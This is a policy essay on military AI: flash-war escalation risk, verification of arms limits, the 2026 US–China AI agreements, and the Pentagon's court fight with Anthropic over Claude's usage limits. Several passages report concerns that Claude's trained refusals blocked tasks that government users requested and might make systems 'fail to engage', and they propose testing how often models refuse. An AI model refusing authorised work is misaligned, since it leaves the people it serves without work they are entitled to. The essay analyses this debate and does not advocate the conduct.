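Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which two countries' automated weapons react to each other and start a conflict that neither government wants. The 2010 flash crash is an appealing comparison because its trading programs also followed their own rules and together produced a result that none of their owners intended.

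Suppose two air-defence systems face each other across a border. Each answers the other's last action within two seconds, one step higher on a ten-step scale that begins with switching on a radar and ends with a large missile attack. They would go from the first step to the last within 18 seconds. If one side required a person's approval for anything above step 4, the exchange would stop at step 4 or 5, within six or eight seconds, as long as the other side acted only in response.

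Failures in automated trading support this fear. Knight's engineers took 45 minutes to stop one faulty system in their own building, and one of their attempts to fix it made it worse. Officers may not understand a fault in time either. Firms could not have discovered the risk of the 2010 crash by testing their programs separately, and armed forces cannot test their systems together with an enemy's.

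Flash crashes are weak evidence of how likely a flash war is. Thousands of traders meet on a few exchanges and make millions of trades a day, so rare combinations of events come up fairly often. Automated weapons from opposing countries meet far less often. Traders also expect to make money by acting, while a government that fires by mistake may lose a great deal, so it has reason to set its systems cautiously. Ships and missiles also take time to move, although drones, air defences and cyberattacks can leave only seconds to respond.

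A trading firm that withdraws from a falling market leaves one buyer fewer, so prices fall further, whereas an army that holds its fire gives the other side less to react to, which may slow the conflict. But the exchange's pause in 2010 applied to everyone, and no authority can impose a pause on opposing armed forces. A country that pauses alone gives its enemy time to attack, and its commanders may be unwilling to take that risk when a pause is most needed.

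Armed forces also cannot undo deaths the way exchanges can cancel trades. Most prices had recovered within half an hour of the crash, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades that evening. A government whose soldiers had been killed might retaliate even if it accepted that a machine had made a mistake.

The comparison therefore applies best to drones, air defences and computer networks, where systems can act on one another within seconds. It is weakest for nuclear weapons, because nuclear-armed states say people will decide whether to use them. An automated clash between conventional forces could still start a crisis in which a leader has to make that decision.

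### What regulators and armies could measure

The Bank of England could answer part of the question by publishing the results of Project Logos, including how ordinary programs and human traders behaved in the same simulated market. The most useful experiments would change one thing at a time: the number of different models, the type of AI, the instructions or the rule for halting trade. If ten agents with different models sold at the same time as often as ten agents with the same model, requiring a variety of models would achieve little.

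Real trading records would be better evidence if firms had to report which supplier's model each algorithm depends on, because regulators could then compare firms that share a model with firms that do not. In the ten-firm example, two firms with independent models would both sell by mistake on about 1 stressed day in 400, while two with the same model would do so on 1 in 20. Over 100 stressed days, the first pair would probably make no joint mistakes and the second about five. Firms also sell together for good reasons, so regulators would have to compare firms that had received the same news.

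Reports of near misses would add to this evidence without waiting for a crash. The Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. Supervisors could also run a rehearsal in which many firms switch off the same supplier's service on the same day, and see how many of their backups work. A firm that tested its backup alone would not discover that other firms planned to use the same one.

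Armed forces have much less to study. They could start by running their own automated systems against simulated opponents that follow many different rules, because they do not know which rules a real enemy uses. The most useful result would be the share of encounters that passed a dangerous level of escalation before a person could have stepped in. If that share stayed close to zero even with aggressive opponents, fears of a flash war would look exaggerated for those systems. If a few small changes to the opponent's rules led to rapid escalation, commanders would have good reason to require human approval at a lower level of escalation, even if that slowed their systems.

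## Whether rivals, governments and suppliers would keep to limits

Commanders who slow their systems for safety will want to know whether their rivals have done the same. Opponents of restriction argue that limits restrain only the states that obey them, so those states would fall behind in the race that Hegseth describes. The argument is strongest where a state would gain a lot by breaking a limit and could do so undetected.

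### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors have mostly relied on things they can count or measure. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads.

Inspectors have nothing similar to measure in AI. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can look identical to one that doesn't, because the only difference may be a software setting. An army could show inspectors the first version and load the second later the same day. Inspectors who examined the software might learn how it recognises targets, and so how to fool it, which gives every army a reason to refuse them access. Even full access might not show whether an army was complying. Fujimoto and Benz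 judge that methods for studying the inside of a neural network are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and private companies lead its development. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) finds that the great powers have little interest in a new agreement.

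### Limits that protect the state that adopts them

A state doesn't always need an inspector to make it behave. In simple terms, it has reason to keep a limit when:

(added chance of an accident × cost of the accident) + (chance of being caught × penalty) > advantage from breaking the limit

A country that breaks a limit on software may have almost no chance of being caught, so whether it complies depends mostly on the risk of an accident. A country with missile submarines at sea gains only a few minutes by letting software launch its nuclear weapons, and a mistake could destroy the country. It therefore has good reason to keep people in charge whatever its rivals do. The United States was mainly trying to prevent its own mistakes when it put electronic locks on its nuclear weapons and required two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack.

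A limit on autonomous drones would be harder to maintain. A drone that can attack on its own still works when an enemy jams the link to its operator. This is a large advantage, and the drone's mistakes may kill mostly foreigners. A government would therefore have much less reason to keep the limit unless others could catch it cheating.

Whether self-interest leads states to keep limits also depends on what their leaders believe. A defence secretary who thinks delay is more dangerous than a misbehaving AI system will see less reason to keep a safeguard. A government losing a war may also value the advantage of dropping the safeguard more than it did in peacetime. Self-interest is therefore a fairly good guarantee against automated nuclear launch by a state whose forces can survive an attack, but a poor one against autonomous weapons in a long conventional war.

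### Inspecting procedures instead of code

Inspectors could watch what people do without examining the software. At an exercise, they could see whether a launch order needs two officers, whether either officer can refuse, and whether warning computers are connected to the launch system. These checks would not reveal how the software classifies a missile.

Suppose a country has 20 command posts and has secretly removed the second officer from four of them. Inspectors who visit three posts at random have about a 51% chance of including at least one of those four, and about a 79% chance if they visit six. Random visits could therefore expose missing staff, equipment or training if the country had too little notice to fill the gaps, but they would not reveal an automatic mode that the country kept switched off until a war.

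Records could help after an incident. Each day, a state could give its rival a short code computed from that day's approval records, while keeping the records secret. If the state later showed the rival the records, the rival could recompute the code and see whether anyone had changed them. But this would not prove that the records were accurate when officers made them.

Rivals can also tell each other about their safeguards without inspections. Each side has a selfish reason to do so, because a false alarm in Beijing could kill people in Washington. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expects the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods of testing for false alarms would be safer than sharing the weaknesses a test had found.

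### Telling a rival about an accident

The Cold War gives some reason to think that rivals will use a channel for explaining themselves if they have one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the centres' role grew to cover computer incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference. War on the Rocks calls such arrangements confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

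Agreements to share military information are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such European agreement, the Vienna Document. But a state that stops sharing also gives its rivals a warning they would not have had without the agreement.

AI gives rival governments new reasons to call each other. During the American campaign in Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over a false AI-generated intelligence report, according to War on the Rocks. In an article that The Straits Times quotes, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent had broken into sensitive infrastructure by accident. Because a deliberate attacker could also claim an accident, the caller would need to give details that the other side could check, such as which computers the agent had reached and how to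 block it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI. Neither government's summary defined an incident. The Chinese account added that AI "must be kept under human control", which War on the Rocks compares to the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. The channel will need lasting support in both governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that an earlier AI dialogue, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

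Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But twice in the same interview, he said the agreement covered only "major" military actions or operations. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account seems to have been more general. According to the summary in Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi wants closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The summary does not mention military decisions.

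The 2026 meetings therefore added a channel and a dialogue, but there are no reports of a joint text renewing the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding now extends to conventional war, which would be an important change, but it may also require less human control. A commander who releases a swarm of drones is "involved" in the operation even if the drones choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do.

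Trump, Xi and Putin also met as a group for the first time during the trip, but agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Anthropic's two limits

Companies that supply a government's AI can also limit how it is used. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these two limits led to a public break.

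In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

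The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon denied wanting the uses that Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

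Even if the Pentagon wanted neither use, accepting the limits could have led to disputes with Anthropic over what counted as autonomous warfare, perhaps during a battle. Anthropic could equally ask why it should rely on the law when American law does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's own directive allows weapons to select targets.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened either to exclude the company or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on unrelated work.

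### Two designations, two rulings

In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed both to protect government systems, but worded them differently.

| | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Section 4713, enacted in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered besides sabotage and malicious functions | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
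| Court that reviewed the designation | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had hidden access to Claude, and the evidence showed that the company could not view the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model in use. Officials had also acted as if they trusted the company. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, and on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

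Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, replied that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

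The Washington court gave that uncertainty much more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he wrote that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

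Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing every system that used Claude. It rejected the retaliation claim because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy, and excluded it only when it refused a contract term.

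Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive conduct, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, she warned, a contractor with lawful restrictions would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority's reasoning could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

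The courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits. Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy was purely contractual, while Katsas wrote that the company could enforce restrictions through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon is already running but could train the next one to refuse more tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, so the danger depends on whether those tests would reveal a refusal. The example that government lawyers repeatedly cited in San Francisco came from a public health agency using Claude's ordinary commercial version, not the one for national security work.

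Anthropic asked for a rehearing in the Washington case on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. Until the court rules, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other federal agencies may use it.

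### What other suppliers accepted

Less is public about other companies' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns, but he was negotiating at the time and had reason to make Anthropic feel isolated. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater", but a rival's criticism is weak evidence of what the layer does.

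The strongest evidence is Hegseth's January strategy, which told officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this clause can still warn the Pentagon about faults, but it would struggle to justify refusing a lawful task.

If one company refuses, the Pentagon may also just use another company's model. If five suppliers had equally capable models, and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. A company's refusal matters more if its model is much better than the others, or if Congress or other suppliers find its reasons persuasive.

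### Company terms, military policy or law?

The dispute over Claude raises the question of who should set limits on military AI. Company terms, military policy and legislation differ in how easy it is to change them, check that the military obeys them, and enforce them.

| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Who can see whether the military obeys it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company terms | The company and the buyer, in a new contract; the buyer can also change supplier | Mostly the military, since the company may be unable to see how it uses the model | The company, by going to court, ending the contract or training the model to refuse |
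| Military policy | The defence secretary, without a vote | Pentagon officials, and Congress if they tell it | Commanders and senior officials, who may also have power to grant waivers |
| Legislation | Congress, usually with the president's signature | Congress, internal watchdogs and sometimes courts | Courts and prosecutors, and Congress through its control of money |

The Pentagon has a good argument that a company should not have the final say over how an army fights. Voters cannot remove Amodei, Anthropic could change its terms for commercial reasons, and an army with ten suppliers might have to follow ten sets of rules. Anthropic also has a good argument that it knows how its models fail, and that nobody should have to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe.

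These arguments are compatible if suppliers, the military and legislators each set different kinds of limits. A supplier can publish its test results, say which uses it has not tested and decline to sell for those uses. The military can base its training and operating rules on that information. Decisions meant to outlast a contract or a defence secretary's term, such as whether any weapon may choose human targets, belong in legislation.

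A contract for "all lawful uses" makes legislation more important, because the buyer may do whatever the law does not forbid. The Senate committee's draft and the other pending bills would change what the buyer may do with every supplier's model, including models whose makers asked for no limits. But legislation is slow, and Congress cannot enforce a ban on a secret programme unless somebody tells it what the programme does.

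A supplier could address much of the Pentagon's practical fear by disclosing every task it has knowingly trained a model to refuse. Officers would then know about these refusals before an operation and could use something else for those tasks. Testing could not settle the remaining disagreement about who has the authority to set limits.

### Evidence that limits hold

The first sign of a serious US–China agreement would be a single text published by both governments. It should specify which actions require a person, what that person must be able to see and stop, and which AI incidents each side must report. The governments could test the channel for reporting incidents by making unannounced calls and recording how long each side took to put a qualified person on the line. A real incident would be a better test, especially if the side at fault reported it before the other discovered it.

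Visits to nuclear command exercises could show whether safeguards exist in practice. Repeated visits over several years would be more convincing than one, since a country can stage a single demonstration. To check limits on autonomous weapons, investigators could examine wreckage and recorded signals. If drones kept choosing new targets after jamming had cut their links to operators, a claim that a person approved every attack would be hard to believe.

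The Pentagon could measure the risk of unexpected refusals by giving each new model thousands of realistic, authorised tasks. If a model refused none of 3,000 varied tasks, testers could be 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks of the same kind. They would still need separate tests for unusual operations, where a refusal would be more likely and more harmful.

It would be harder to show that the military was obeying a ban. Suppose it gives a model a million tasks, of which 20 are forbidden. An auditor who checked 300 tasks at random would have about a 0.6% chance of finding a forbidden one. Auditors would do better to search the records for mentions of weapons, surveillance databases and programme names, and to protect staff who report violations. Auditors would need access to classified systems, which a supplier may not have, so the work would probably fall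 to the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional committees.

Congress could also require the Pentagon to report every waiver of its rules on autonomous weapons, with a public total and the details in a classified annex. A low total in peacetime would give outsiders little evidence that the rules restrained commanders. They would have much better evidence if the total stayed low during a war in which jamming made human control a military disadvantage.
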